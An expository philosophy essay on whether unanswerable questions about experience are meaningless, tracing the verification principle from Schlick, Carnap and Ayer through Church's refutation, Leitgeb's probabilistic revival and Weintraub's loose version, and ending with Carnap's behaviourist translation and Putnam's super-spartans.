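# Whether unanswerable questions about the mind are meaningless, and how far science can reach into experience

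## What does it mean to call a question about the mind unanswerable?

Some questions about the mind seem impossible to answer. Do you and I see the same red when we look at a ripe tomato, or does it look to you the way grass looks to me? Is a crab conscious? Why does brain activity come with any experience at all? Philosophers call this last question the hard problem. They disagree about the answers, and at least as much about what makes the questions difficult. Some think there is a fact that nobody can discover, while others suspect that the questions are badly put and there is no fact to discover.

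Somebody has usually already answered a question that others call unanswerable. In *On the Pragmatics of Unanswerable Questions*, the philosopher Peter Kügler points out that people who make this claim know the existing answers and think they are not just false but hardly answers at all. Their claim therefore depends on a standard for what counts as a proper answer. One of Kügler's examples is the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond, who in lectures of 1872 and 1880 listed problems he thought nobody would ever solve, including how sense impressions arise from material conditions. Du Bois-Reymond meant that no account in terms of the combinations and movements of bits of matter could solve such a problem. Someone willing to accept another sort of explanation need not agree that the problem is insoluble.

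### Experience and what it does

The word "conscious" covers several things, and the philosopher Ned Block (1994) separates two of them in *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness*. The first is phenomenal consciousness, or experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is for a person tasting liquorice but presumably not for a kidney filtering blood. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, an abridged version of the same article, Block lists seeing, hearing, smelling, tasting and having pains as examples, and would add thoughts, wants and emotions. The last group is more open to dispute than experiences of colour and pain. Michael Tye, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry, holds that no experience of thinking remains once we take away the inner voice, images and feelings that accompany a thought.

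Qualia (singular: quale) are the felt characters of experiences. In Tye's example, a customer in a paint store looks at a bright turquoise patch and then at a dull brown one. The two experiences differ in what they are like, and that is a difference in qualia. It is hard to deny that there are qualia in this broad sense, but the word also has stricter senses. In 1929 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis used it for properties of "sense data", inner objects that we supposedly perceive in place of outer ones. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the term had largely lost that connection by the second half of the century. Daniel Dennett used it for properties of experience that are intrinsic, nonphysical, impossible to put into words, and known without any possibility of error by the person who has them. A philosopher who says there are no qualia may be denying only that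 anything meets Dennett's description, and may still agree that turquoise looks different from brown.

A functional description of a mental state covers its causes, its effects and its links to other states. A functional description of pain might say that injury causes it, and that it makes a person pull their hand away, believe something is wrong and want the pain to stop. This description doesn't mention how pain feels. Some philosophers think it leaves the feeling out, while others think a full enough functional description would leave nothing out.

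Block's second kind of consciousness, access-consciousness (or "access"), is functional in this sense. A mental state is access-conscious when it is available for report, reasoning and the control of action. The absence of access is easiest to see in blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the primary visual cortex. An experimenter flashes a vertical line into the blind part of a patient's visual field, and the patient reports seeing nothing. Yet when asked to guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal, some patients reliably guess correctly. Information about the line has reached the brain and affects the guess, but the patient cannot report it unprompted or reason with it. Block points out that the patient seems to lack both experience and access, so the case cannot show that experience is what makes information usable.

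Each of the three opening questions has a related question about function that experimenters know how to study. They can investigate whether you and I sort paint chips in the same way, whether a hungry crab will give up food to avoid a shock, and which brain processes allow people to report what they see. The evidence on these matters is third-person, meaning that it is available in the same way to any observer. The difficulty arises when someone accepts all of this evidence and still asks about the experience itself, which seems to be available only to its subject, from the first-person point of view.

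### In practice and in principle

Many questions have answers that nobody will ever learn, and most of them trouble no one. Moritz Schlick, a professor in Vienna, was the central figure of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to rid philosophy of problems that no inquiry could settle. His *Unanswerable Questions* (1935) gives some deliberately silly examples. One asks what Plato was doing at eight o'clock on the morning he turned fifty. Another asks for Homer's weight at the moment he began the *Iliad*, and a third asks whether a three-inch silver fish is lying on the far side of the moon.

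In each of these cases, Schlick argued, only an accident prevents an answer. Plato's friends took no notes that morning, or the notes got lost. Probably nobody weighed Homer, and his body no longer exists, but we know how to weigh human bodies, so we can describe what would have settled the question. Schlick called this an empirical impossibility. He distinguished it from a logical impossibility, where nobody could even describe a way of finding the answer. The more familiar terms are "in practice" and "in principle". A question is unanswerable in practice if some circumstance that could have been different prevents an answer, and unanswerable in principle if no change in circumstances would make it answerable.

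Schlick wrote that a journey around the moon "will never take place", but he insisted that only brute facts prevented it, because the moon is far away, always keeps the same side towards us, and has no air to breathe. Thirty-three years later, on Christmas Eve 1968, Frank Borman, Jim Lovell and William Anders became the first people to orbit the moon, as NASA's *Apollo 8* page records, and the first to see its far side. The most recent crew to go there, that of Artemis II, flew around the far side on 6 April 2026 (NASA, 2026), on the first human journey to the moon since 1972 (Cutmore, 2026, *Artemis II in pictures*). Schlick's forecast was wrong, but his distinction still holds, because the obstacle was one of fact, as he had said. A three-inch silver fish could still be lying there unnoticed, and looking for it would now take money and a great deal of patience.

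If a law of nature prevents us from answering a question, Schlick still counted it as unanswerable only in practice, provided we can say how the law would have to differ for us to find the answer. For example, we cannot find out whether it is raining on a planet so remote that no signal from it will ever reach us. On Schlick's usage, this question is unanswerable only in practice, because we can imagine faster signals, though many people would call it unanswerable in principle. His usage leaves few questions that could be unanswerable in principle. Schlick himself thought there were none, because he held that a question with no conceivable route to an answer has no meaning. One can use his distinction without accepting that claim, which rests on a theory of meaning.

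In Kügler's restatement, a question is empirically unanswerable if we know a method for answering it but cannot apply it, and logically unanswerable if no method would help even under ideal conditions. A question could also fall between the two, if there is a method that nobody has thought of yet. For example, we have no agreed test for whether a crab has experiences, but that alone does not show that such a test is impossible.

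Still, questions about experience look different from the question of Homer's weight, which we could have answered by putting him on a scale. The obvious ways to find out whether you and I see the same red are to compare our words, how we sort colour chips, or our brain scans. But each comparison only gives us another fact about what seeing does or how brains work, and someone could accept that fact and still ask whether we see the same red. This is why people suspect that the question is unanswerable in principle. Their suspicion is as much about what the question means as about what we can find out.

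### Five verdicts

When we repeatedly fail to answer a question about the mind, we can explain the failure in at least five ways. These explanations are easiest to tell apart if we take them in order, starting with the harshest.

A question called unanswerable may be a pseudo-question, which has the grammar of a question although nothing is being asked. Schlick's example is "How much does philosophy weigh?" He also called "What is the nature of time?" a pseudo-question unless the person asking explains what would count as an answer. A scientist might supply that explanation and turn the words into a real question, though it may not be the one the questioner wanted.

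A meaningful question may still rest on a false presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* entry uses the example "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" Both direct answers, that there was and that there was not, require that the meeting occurred. If it never did, the right response is to say so, which logicians call a corrective answer. The question is still meaningful, because we have to understand it to see what is wrong with it. Schlick's question about Homer's weight may well rest on a false presupposition too, since many scholars doubt that any one person composed the *Iliad*.

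Sometimes a question's assumptions are sound, but there is no fact of the matter. One example is whether the everyday speech of Rome in the year 800 was still Latin. Even if we had recordings of every conversation in the city and knew precisely how people talked, we might find that neither the recordings nor the meaning of "Latin" settled the question. More evidence would not help, because no information is missing.

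A question may also be unanswerable because it has a definite answer that nobody can know. Plato did something at eight o'clock on a particular morning, even if he only slept, but in practice we cannot find out what. Examples of definite answers that are unknowable in principle are much harder to agree on, even outside the philosophy of mind. Du Bois-Reymond proposed the essence of matter and force as an example. The contemporary philosopher Colin McGinn, whom Kügler treats as his heir, speaks of "mysteries", questions that fall outside what a given kind of creature can grasp. In this sense, an answer that nobody can know is one that no creature built like us can know.

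The mildest diagnosis is that someone can know the answer, but not through science. For example, we know by calculation, without observing anything, that 13 is the smallest prime number greater than 12, so there are ways of knowing besides observation and experiment. Anyone who counts mathematics as a science will want a different example, and some philosophers would say that none exists. The young Ludwig Wittgenstein identified the totality of true propositions with the whole of natural science, which leaves no truths outside science. In the case of the mind, the usual candidate is what people know of their own experience, such as a woman's knowledge that her head hurts, which she needs no instrument to acquire.

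Each diagnosis includes a claim that the previous one rules out, so nobody can consistently apply two of them to the same question, understood in the same way. But a small change of wording can change which diagnosis applies. For example, "On which day did the people of Rome stop speaking Latin?" presupposes that there was such a day, and there was not. A change of theory can also change the diagnosis. A minority of philosophers hold that even vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot locate, and on their view the question about the year 800 has an answer that nobody can know.

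It is hard to distinguish questions with a false presupposition from questions with no fact of the matter. On one influential account, by the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, a question presupposes whatever must be true for it to have a correct answer. But then every question presupposes that there is a fact of the matter, so any question without one has a false presupposition. Truth-values do not separate the two verdicts either. Rumfitt (1998), in *Presupposition*, describes a view, named after the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson, on which "Kepler died in misery" would be neither true nor false if Kepler had never existed, and many people would say the same about "Romans in 800 spoke Latin". To keep the verdicts distinct, we have to reserve "false presupposition" for cases where the question depends on something more specific, such as a meeting or a man, and that thing is missing.

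The question about red could be unanswerable in any of these five ways. Perhaps nobody has explained what "the same" means when we compare two people's experiences, and until someone does, the words don't express a question. Perhaps the words are clear but assume that each of us has a private colour quality to compare, when no such qualities exist. The qualities might exist, but there might be no fact about whether yours matches mine. There might be such a fact, but one that nobody could ever find out. Or someone could find out by philosophical argument, for example, but not by experiment.

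In conversation, and fairly often in print, people use "meaningless" for any of the first three verdicts, though strictly it fits only the pseudo-question. A clerk who had not heard that the meeting was cancelled could look for the quorum in the minutes, but nobody could begin to look for the weight of philosophy. This loose usage can make an argument appear to prove more than it does. If someone shows that "conscious" is a vague word, it may follow that some animals are borderline cases, but it does not follow that "Is a crab conscious?" is nonsense, or even that crabs are among the borderline cases.

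Surveys of professional philosophers distinguish some of these responses. The discussion document for the *PhilPapers Survey 2020* reproduces the reply options from the 2009 round, which let respondents say that a question was too unclear to answer, that there was no fact of the matter, or that they were agnostic or undecided. No option specifically covered false presuppositions, so respondents who thought a question rested on a mistake had to choose "reject both" or "other". PhilPeople, which publishes the 2020 results, counts the first three replies as neutral when it computes averages.

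## Does a question need a possible test in order to have a meaning?

Schlick held that a question has no meaning if there is no conceivable way to answer it. His claim rests on the verification principle, which says that a statement about the world has meaning only if some possible experience would count for or against it. The principle covers questions too, because to ask a question is to ask which of several statements is true. Carl Hempel, a German-born philosopher of science, gives the usual wording in *Problems and changes in the empiricist criterion of meaning* (1950). His version exempts self-contradictory statements and analytic ones, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", which are true because of what their words mean and need no support from experience.

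The encyclopedia entry *Verifiability Principle* credits the first explicit formulation of the principle to Friedrich Waismann, in a 1930 paper. Schlick said that his views about meaning owed a great deal to conversations with Wittgenstein, but philosophers still disagree about whether the Vienna Circle understood Wittgenstein correctly. *Wittgenstein's Verificationism and the Greatest Blunder of Analytic Philosophy* (2026), a paper written for a Wittgenstein colloquium, argues that the Circle misread him when it used his idea to attack metaphysics. Even if it did, the Circle's arguments might still be good. If so, they show that any question about experience that no possible test could settle is meaningless.

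### The case for the principle

Schlick sketched his argument in 1935 and gave it at greater length a year later, in *Meaning and verification* (1936). It has five steps:

1. To understand a sentence is to know how to use it, which means knowing in what circumstances it would be true and in what circumstances false.
2. To explain what a question means is therefore to describe how one would find the answer. Explanations in words eventually give way to examples, as when an adult teaches a child "blue" by pointing at something blue, so they lead back to experience.
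3. The description need not be one that anybody can carry out. It may even require different laws of nature.
4. If nobody could describe any way of finding the answer, nobody could explain what the question means.
5. Words whose meaning nobody could explain do not ask anything, so no real question is unanswerable in principle.

Schlick illustrated the first step with a friend who asks to visit a country with a sky "three times as blue" as England's. Every word is familiar, but English has no rule for multiplying a colour by a number. The friend can supply a rule, perhaps by naming a physical measure of how clear the sky is, and then we can start looking for the country. Schlick concluded that people give sentences their meanings by laying down rules for using them, and that sentences do not contain meanings the way shells contain nuts.

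This makes the principle more generous than it first sounds. A statement can be verifiable before anyone has verified it, and we can verify a prediction by waiting. Schlick even counted survival after death as an ordinary empirical hypothesis, because each of us could test it by dying.

Schlick argued that if a question had a further meaning, beyond anything that could bear on its answer, nobody could communicate it. Anyone who managed to explain this meaning would have described something that could in principle bear on the answer, so it would not be extra. The argument is strong if the only way to explain a question is to describe how one would answer it.

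Schlick's model was Albert Einstein's treatment of simultaneity. Suppose lightning strikes a railway line in two places far apart. Einstein used a test to explain what it means for both strikes to happen at the same time. An observer halfway between the two places should see both flashes at once. A passenger on a moving train who applies the same test can get a different result from someone standing beside the track. Einstein's philosophical opponents said they knew what "simultaneous" meant without any test. Schlick said he was not writing for anyone who agreed with them.

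The example shows how useful it can be to ask for a test. Einstein's demand exposed an assumption that hardly anyone had noticed, that two distant events either are or are not simultaneous, whoever does the measuring. But it doesn't show that the older question was meaningless. Earlier physicists understood well enough what it would be for two strikes to be simultaneous for everybody, and they built successful theories on the idea. Relativity showed that events have no single order in time of the kind they had assumed, so their question seems more like one with a false presupposition than a pseudo-question. Einstein's definition also won acceptance as part of a theory whose predictions proved correct, and a general doctrine about meaning has no such support.

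Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Vienna Circle, had already proposed a similar requirement in *Pseudo Problems in Philosophy* (1928). He called a statement "testable" if we can say what conditions would give us an experience that supports it or its denial. A statement has "factual content" if we can at least conceive of such an experience and describe it. We can test "There is a three-legged table in the next room" by going to look. Nobody knows how to find the colour described in "There is a certain red whose sight causes terror", so that statement is not testable. It still has factual content, because we can describe the experience of seeing a red and feeling terror at it, which would support the statement. Carnap required only factual content, since scientists discuss conjectures that they do not yet know how to test.

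Carnap then imagined introducing the word "Jupiter" by a rule: "Jupiter rumbles" is true of a place and time if one can hear thunder there. Someone who hears that Jupiter will rumble at noon now knows what to expect, even though nobody has said what Jupiter is. But a speaker might also say that Jupiter is sitting in a particular cloud, and add that neither the look of the cloud nor any other perception could reveal him. Carnap put this sentence first in a list, followed by "This rock is sad", "This triangle is virtuous", "Berlin horse blue", and eventually "bu ba bi" and a row of punctuation marks. If we accept the first item as meaningful, he argued, any boundary we draw further down between meaningful and meaningless will be arbitrary.

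That seems wrong, because "Jupiter is sitting in this cloud" implies that something is in the cloud and contradicts "This cloud is empty", whereas "bu ba bi" neither implies nor contradicts anything. *Vindicating the verifiability criterion* (Hannes Leitgeb, 2023) quotes the philosopher of science Elliott Sober making a similar point about the sentence "undetectable angels exist". Sober agrees that nobody can test the sentence, but points out that we know what it says and how it relates to other statements.

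Carnap's real target was the dispute between realists, who hold that physical things exist independently of our perceptions, and idealists, who hold that only perceptions and other conscious processes are real. He imagined a realist geographer and an idealist geographer going to Africa to find out whether a legendary mountain exists. They would agree about whether it is there, where it is and how high it is. They would disagree only when they spoke as philosophers, and then neither could propose an observation that would settle the matter. Carnap concluded that the dispute has no content, and he treated the question of whether other people's minds are real in the same way.

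### Does the principle pass its own test?

In 1937 the British philosopher A. C. Ewing asked whether the principle meets its own requirement. It does not seem to be true by the definition of "meaningful", and it is hard to think of an experience that would count for or against it. If there is none, the principle is meaningless by its own standard.

One reply is that the principle is a convention, which cannot be false and so cannot refute itself. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer defended the principle in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), and in his introduction to the second edition ten years later, he called it a definition, though not an entirely arbitrary one. He thought it captured the sense in which we understand scientific hypotheses and everyday remarks. But he admitted that metaphysicians would probably decline to adopt it, and he now thought that getting rid of metaphysics would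 also require analysing particular metaphysical arguments in detail. In *Verificationism Revisited*, Ruth Weintraub asks why anyone should obey the principle if it is only a convention.

Another reply is that the principle is a correct analysis of what "meaningful" means. Weintraub concedes that a correct analysis need not be obvious, but she doubts that this one fits the way people use the word. Schlick claimed only to be stating how people have always assigned meanings, in daily life and in science, not to be offering a theory. But if the principle describes what people do, cases in which they seem to understand an untestable statement count against it.

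The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett suggested that the verification principle has meaning as part of a theory of how language works. Weintraub observes that, on this view, a statement can be meaningful because it belongs to a theory we can assess, even if it is neither analytic nor testable by experience. Metaphysicians will want to say the same of the statements in their own theories.

In mathematics, at least, philosophers have developed a theory of this kind in detail. Dummett and the logicians Dag Prawitz and Per Martin-Löf hold that what counts as a proof of a statement determines its meaning. For example, we may assert "A and B" once we have proved A and proved B, and on their view this rule gives the meaning of "and". *From the Notebooks to the Investigations and Beyond* (2025) objects that, as a reading of Wittgenstein, this ignores how he later corrected himself. The theory is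 also easier to apply to mathematics than to experience, because mathematicians largely agree on what a proof is, while there is no comparable agreement on what would establish that two people's experiences are alike.

At the end of his *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein called his own propositions nonsense and compared them to a ladder that the reader should throw away after climbing it. Weintraub answers that we can throw away a ladder only if we have something else to stand on. If the principle is nonsense, it cannot have shown that any other sentence is nonsense.

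Ewing's objection therefore limits what a defender of the principle can claim, but does not refute the principle. The principle could be a definition, which applies only to those who accept it, or a claim about language, which has to fit the examples.

### Church's proof

Anyone who wants to use the principle to settle disputes also needs an exact version of it. If observations must be able to prove a statement conclusively, then "Arsenic is poisonous" is meaningless, because it covers an unlimited number of cases. If they must instead be able to refute it conclusively, then "There is at least one red swan" is meaningless, because no number of white swans rules out a red one somewhere else. Accepting statements of either kind still excludes "Every question has an answer", as the lecture notes *Verificationism* (2011) point out. We cannot examine every question to prove it, and to refute it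 we would have to establish that some question has no answer.

Ayer therefore required only that some observation be relevant to whether the statement is true. In 1936 he defined relevance by deduction, so that a statement is verifiable if, together with other premises, it implies an observation statement that those premises do not imply by themselves. For example, "Arsenic is poisonous" and "This mouse has eaten arsenic" together imply that the mouse will get sick, which the second statement alone does not.

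But Ayer put no limits on the other premises. For example, one can start with "The Absolute is lazy", a parody of the metaphysics of the British idealist F. H. Bradley, and add the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white." Together they imply "This is white", which the added premise does not imply by itself. The same method works for any sentence, so every sentence counts as meaningful. Isaiah Berlin pointed this out, and Ayer conceded it in 1946.

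His new version restricted the premises. It defines two ways of being verifiable:

- A statement is directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if together with one or more observation statements it implies a further observation statement that they do not imply alone.
- A statement is indirectly verifiable if together with other premises it implies a directly verifiable statement that those premises do not imply alone. Each of these premises must be analytic, directly verifiable, or already shown to be indirectly verifiable.

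Ayer now said that a non-analytic statement has meaning only if it is verifiable in one of these ways. The premise about the lazy Absolute and the white thing no longer seems to count as verifiable.

The American logician Alonzo Church showed that the new version fails as well, in a review that takes up two pages of a journal, *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (1949). His proof needs three observation statements, none of which implies either of the others. Let O1 be "The kettle is hot", O2 "The lamp is on" and O3 "The door is open", and let S be any statement you like, such as "The Absolute is lazy". Writing ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", we can build a compound statement M:

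M = (¬O1 ∧ O2) ∨ (O3 ∧ ¬S)

In words, either the kettle is not hot and the lamp is on, or the door is open and the Absolute is not lazy. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose M and O1 are both true. Since the kettle is hot, the left half of M is false, so the right half is true, and the door is open. M and O1 together therefore imply O3.
2. O1 alone does not imply O3. So M, together with an observation statement, implies a new observation statement, which makes M directly verifiable.
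3. Suppose M and S are both true. Since the Absolute is lazy, the right half of M is false, so the left half is true, and the lamp is on. M and S together therefore imply O2.
4. Either M implies O2 by itself or it does not. If it does not, then S adds something. Together with the directly verifiable premise M, it implies an observation statement that M alone does not imply, so S is indirectly verifiable.
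5. If M does imply O2 by itself, then each half of M must imply O2, because M is true whenever either half is. In particular, O3 and ¬S together imply O2.
6. O3 alone does not imply O2. So in this case ¬S, together with an observation statement, implies a new observation statement, and ¬S is directly verifiable.

In either case, S or its denial counts as verifiable. A sentence can hardly be nonsense if its denial makes sense, so S has a meaning. Since S could be any statement, Ayer's definition does not exclude any statement.

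Hempel had a shorter argument that relies on stronger assumptions. "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" implies an observation statement, so it counts as meaningful and must be true or false. Suppose the thing is red. Then the Absolute is lazy if the whole sentence is true, and not lazy if it is false. So "The Absolute is lazy" is true or false, and therefore has a meaning.

Church refuted one definition without showing that every definition must fail, but his proof reveals a general problem. We can combine any sentence with testable ones, and a criterion based only on what the combination implies cannot distinguish the sentences responsible for the implications from the rest. According to the publisher's description of *Minimal Verificationism* (2015), philosophers generally gave up the project in the early 1960s, after decades of failed attempts.

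Leitgeb has recently revived it by using probability in place of deduction. He starts with the sentences a community already understands and the degrees of belief its members might rationally hold. A new sentence has meaning for them if learning it would change the probability of at least one sentence they already understand. Suppose you hear that the tennis player Carlos Alcaraz won 35 out of 50 drop shots at a tournament. If you know what a drop shot is, you become more confident that he won 35 out of 50 attempts to drop the ball just behind the net. If you have no idea what a drop shot is, your confidence barely changes.

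This connects meaning with evidence through simple mathematics. Learning A changes the probability of B when P(B|A), the probability of B given A, differs from P(B). If A and B both have probabilities above zero, this is equivalent to P(A ∧ B) ≠ P(A) × P(B). That condition stays the same when A and B are swapped, so it is also equivalent to P(A|B) ≠ P(A). A therefore makes a difference to B exactly when B is evidence for or against A. On Leitgeb's definitions, a sentence has meaning for a community if and only if something the community already understands could confirm or disconfirm it.

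The result is a version of the verification principle that follows from its definitions by valid steps, but whether a sentence counts as meaningful depends on whose beliefs we consider. Leitgeb applies it to Bradley's sentence that the Absolute "enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". Hearing this would not change what a member of the Vienna Circle believed about any observation. It might have done so for Bradley's followers in Oxford, if they already believed that the Absolute had something to do with biological evolution. The sentence would then be meaningful in Oxford but not in Vienna. Ayer was trying to exclude the premise that links the Absolute to something we can observe, but here it returns as a belief that some people hold. Leitgeb accepts this, and says that the criterion no longer has the normative force the positivists had hoped for.

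### Testing statements together

Ayer's difficulty with "other premises" arose because we hardly ever test a statement without them, not because he drafted carelessly. Suppose you believe water boils at 100 degrees Celsius, but your thermometer shows 97 when the water starts to bubble. You could give up the belief, or you could blame the thermometer or the altitude. Ayer used this point against the proposal that a statement must be conclusively refutable to be meaningful. He attributed the proposal to Karl Popper, although Popper offered refutability as a way to distinguish science from non-science.

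Weintraub explains that the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine agreed with the positivists that there is no meaning without the possibility of verification, but drew the more radical conclusion that meaning in this sense belongs to science as a whole. If he is right, we can't dismiss a sentence as meaningless just because no experience would verify it on its own. It may still be a useful part of a theory that predicts a great deal.

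A verificationist can answer that we should hold the rest of our beliefs fixed and ask what difference the sentence makes to them. Leitgeb's version does roughly this, since the probabilities it starts from depend partly on background beliefs. We can then judge single sentences again, but only among people who share the same background beliefs. Carnap's two geographers share everything they need to settle the question about the mountain, but realists and idealists may disagree about what would count as a reason for accepting either view. If they do, they have no common background to hold fixed.

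### A ship that nobody will ever see again

Some statements seem clear even though nobody will ever be able to check them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, imagines a spaceship that leaves at nearly the speed of light for a distant supercluster of galaxies. By the time the passengers have set up a colony, the expansion of the universe has accelerated so much that they can never send a message back. Nothing we will ever observe depends on whether the ship still exists or vanished on the way, but anyone asked to pay for the voyage for the colonists' sake would want to know.

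Yudkowsky argues that we need no extra assumption to believe that the ship survives. We already accept simple physical laws on good evidence, and these laws imply that it keeps going. To believe that it vanishes, we would have to add a new law. He thinks untestable statements are often meaningful and almost certainly false. One example is the claim that a chocolate cake formed in the centre of the Sun and then dissolved. We understand this claim because we know what cakes and the Sun are, and what it is for one thing to be inside another.

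Schlick would have accepted questions about the ship as meaningful, because he required only that we can imagine a test, and we can imagine a signal fast enough to bring news of the colony. The example causes trouble for a stricter principle, on which a belief has meaning only if it affects what we should expect to experience. *This Territory Does Not Exist*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, defends that stricter principle for claims about what exists, and replies to Yudkowsky directly. It treats both the statement that the ship "really exists" and its denial as meaningless, so it does not claim that the ship disappears. On this view, physics is a map for predicting experiences, and the map can include a distant ship without anyone having to ask whether a territory matches it.

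The post concedes that altruism is "a tough question" for this view. It adds that the same problem arises for helping people nearby, since on this view the question of whether others have inner experiences is also incoherent, and says that everything will probably "add up to normality" in the end. This position is consistent, but it gives up too much. Someone who pays for the voyage cares about what happens to the colonists, and on this view she cannot state what she cares about. The post's main argument in reply is that nobody has managed to define "really exists" except in terms of expectations. But we understand plenty of words that we cannot define in other terms.

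A follow-up post, *The Short Case for Verificationism* (2020), starts from the idea of a "level IV multiverse", in which every mathematically possible world exists. It argues that we cannot rule out living in such a multiverse, and that if we do, claims about what our world contains are meaningless because we exist in many different worlds at once. Even if we grant all this, it shows only that such claims might be meaningless for all we know. A further argument is needed to show that they are.

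### Truths that nobody knows

In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that seems to threaten any view on which every truth can be known. Suppose p is a truth that nobody ever knows, such as the exact number of hairs on your head this morning. Then "p, and nobody ever knows that p" is also true. If every truth can be known, somebody could know this one. But that person would know p, which would make the second half of the statement false, and nobody can know something false. So if every truth can be known, there are no truths that nobody ever knows, and somebody at some point knows how many hairs you had, which is absurd.

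The proof counts against Schlick's remark, taken literally, that there are in principle no limits to our knowledge, but it does less damage to the verification principle. Weintraub points out that the principle only requires each meaningful statement to have possible evidence for or against it, and that finding evidence sometimes changes the facts. A thermometer can slightly warm or cool the liquid we put it in, but we can work out what the temperature would have been without it. Similarly, if you count your hairs, "p, and nobody knows that p" stops being true, but you learn that it would have been true if you had not counted.

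### A version loose enough to survive

Weintraub thinks the verification principle may well be true if we make it loose enough. In her version, a statement is meaningful if and only if it is logically possible to have evidence for or against it. She counts more than observation as evidence. Simplicity and explanatory power can support a scientific theory, and philosophers can appeal to thought experiments and intuitions about language. The principle now meets its own standard, because we can give reasons for and against it. Her version also drops the claim that a statement's meaning is the method of verifying it, so "There is life on the moon" is about the moon rather than about what astronomers would do to find out.

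But once we loosen the principle this much, it no longer rules out the questions it was meant to dismiss. Suppose someone suggests that everything in the universe, including all the rulers, shrank to half its size last night. No measurement could reveal this, but on Weintraub's version the suggestion is still meaningful, and we have a good reason to reject it, because it is simpler to suppose that nothing of the sort happened. She says the same about the suggestion that some people's colour experiences are inverted. Realism and idealism also count as meaningful rivals, since one of them may explain more than the other. So verificationists can escape the objections only by adopting a version of the principle too weak to show that these questions are meaningless.

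A verificationist who accepted observation as evidence but refused to count simplicity could exclude the shrinking universe, but would also lose our reason for believing in the distant ship. A theory on which things vanish as soon as they are out of reach fits our observations just as well as ordinary physics does, and we reject it because it is needlessly complicated. Leitgeb could instead add a rule to his version about whose degrees of belief count, but the exclusion would then depend on that rule, and a metaphysician would demand an argument for it.

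The dilemma seems to hold even for the few questions that the loose version might still rule out, where neither observation nor simplicity appears to favour any answer. Suppose someone asks whether the whole universe is three metres to the left of where it might have been. Every position seems as good as every other. But simplicity does bear on the question, because it favours a theory on which things have positions only in relation to each other. If that theory is right, the question has a false presupposition, and we had to understand the question to find this out.

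Weintraub has a second argument, which would apply to both strict and loose versions of the principle. To judge that no measurement could reveal the shrinking, we have to work out what the hypothesis implies about rulers, and we can do that only if we understand it. So we cannot use the lack of a test to show that it is meaningless. With "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical but nonsensical sentence, we recognise the nonsense first and conclude from it that there is nothing to test. In both cases, we already know whether the sentence has a meaning before we apply the principle.

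This argument works well for the shrinking universe and less well for Schlick's friend. The friend knows every word in "three times as blue" and may well believe that he has said something. When we ask him what would count as such a sky, and he has no idea, we both learn that he had not settled what he meant. Asking for a test helped because "three times" has no established use with colours. In the shrinking hypothesis, "half", "size" and "everything" keep their ordinary meanings. The person who proposes it can explain exactly what he means without describing a way to find out whether it is true, which is impossible according to Schlick's second step.

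A question can have a meaning without a possible test, provided that its words still mean what they usually do. When no test is conceivable, it makes sense to check whether they do, because many of the hardest questions about the mind use words that people learned in one setting, such as "pain" or "the same colour", in another where people can't apply them in the usual ways.

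## When we speak of another person's experience, do we mean more than what shows?

Children learn the word "pain" when someone gets hurt. A girl falls over and cries, and her father asks where the pain is. Soon she sees her brother crying and holding his knee, and says that he is in pain. She cannot feel what he feels, but most people would say that she is talking about that feeling. Yet any check she makes can only tell her about his words, his movements or his body. If a statement cannot mean more than its possible tests could show, she must be talking about these instead of his feeling.

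### Carnap's translation

Carnap accepted this conclusion in *Pseudo Problems in Philosophy*. He held that we can translate any statement about another person's mind into one about physical events. "A is joyful" may describe what we have already observed, such as A's smile, gestures and words. It may also mean that A will react in a certain way if tested under certain conditions. In both cases, Carnap thought, the psychological and physical statements have the same factual content.

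Carnap agreed that "A is joyful" seems to express more than "A is smiling", and he attributed the difference to the mental images that accompany our words. Someone who says that a bench is small may picture a green bench. Her statement does not include the colour, but she could add that the bench is green. The words may also call up a musical note in her mind, but she cannot add the note to her statement, because it is not the sort of thing that could be true or false of a bench. Carnap thought the joy we imagine when we call A joyful is like the note. We are picturing our own joy, the only joy we have ever felt, and he thought no conceivable fact could connect this picture with A's behaviour.

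Carnap illustrated the point with two psychologists, one of whom is a solipsist and believes that only their own mind is real. Like the two geographers, they can agree on every finding, so he concluded that their dispute has no content either.

This follows only if we already accept the verification principle. The translation also gives "joyful" two meanings. When A says "I am joyful", she is talking about a feeling. If I reply "No, you aren't", on Carnap's view I am talking about her face and conduct. So we would not be contradicting each other, although we obviously are.

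### People who feel pain and never show it

Logical behaviourism is the doctrine that statements about the mind are really statements about actual and possible behaviour. In *Brains and Behavior*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1965) traced its appeal to a success in mathematics. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had identified the number two with the set of all two-membered sets and treated the other whole numbers similarly, which made arithmetic part of set theory. Logical behaviourists hoped to translate statements about pain into statements about behaviour in the same way, but nobody ever did. By the 1960s, defenders claimed only that the meaning of "pain" guarantees some looser link to behaviour, for example that people in pain normally wince or cry out.

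Putnam thought that "pain" works more like the name of a disease. Doctors once recognised polio by its symptoms. After they discovered the virus, they found that some patients with every symptom had never had polio, and that someone could have polio with none of the textbook symptoms. If "polio" had simply meant the symptoms, any doctor who had earlier said "He has all the symptoms, but this may not be polio" would have contradicted himself. It makes more sense to say that the word always stood for whatever normally causes the symptoms. Similarly, pain normally causes wincing and crying, so it is not the same thing as that behaviour.

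Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans", who have trained themselves for ideological reasons never to wince, scream or sweat. They feel pain and dislike it, but even in agony they mention it in a pleasant voice. A behaviourist might object that their children still cry, so Putnam supposed that after millions of years the babies are born already speaking the language and sharing the adults' beliefs. Finally he imagined an "X-world" where people don't even report pain. They pretend not to know what it is, though one of them may be thinking that if it goes on for another minute he will scream and disgrace his family. If this story does not contradict itself, then being in pain does not imply any behaviour, not even probable behaviour.

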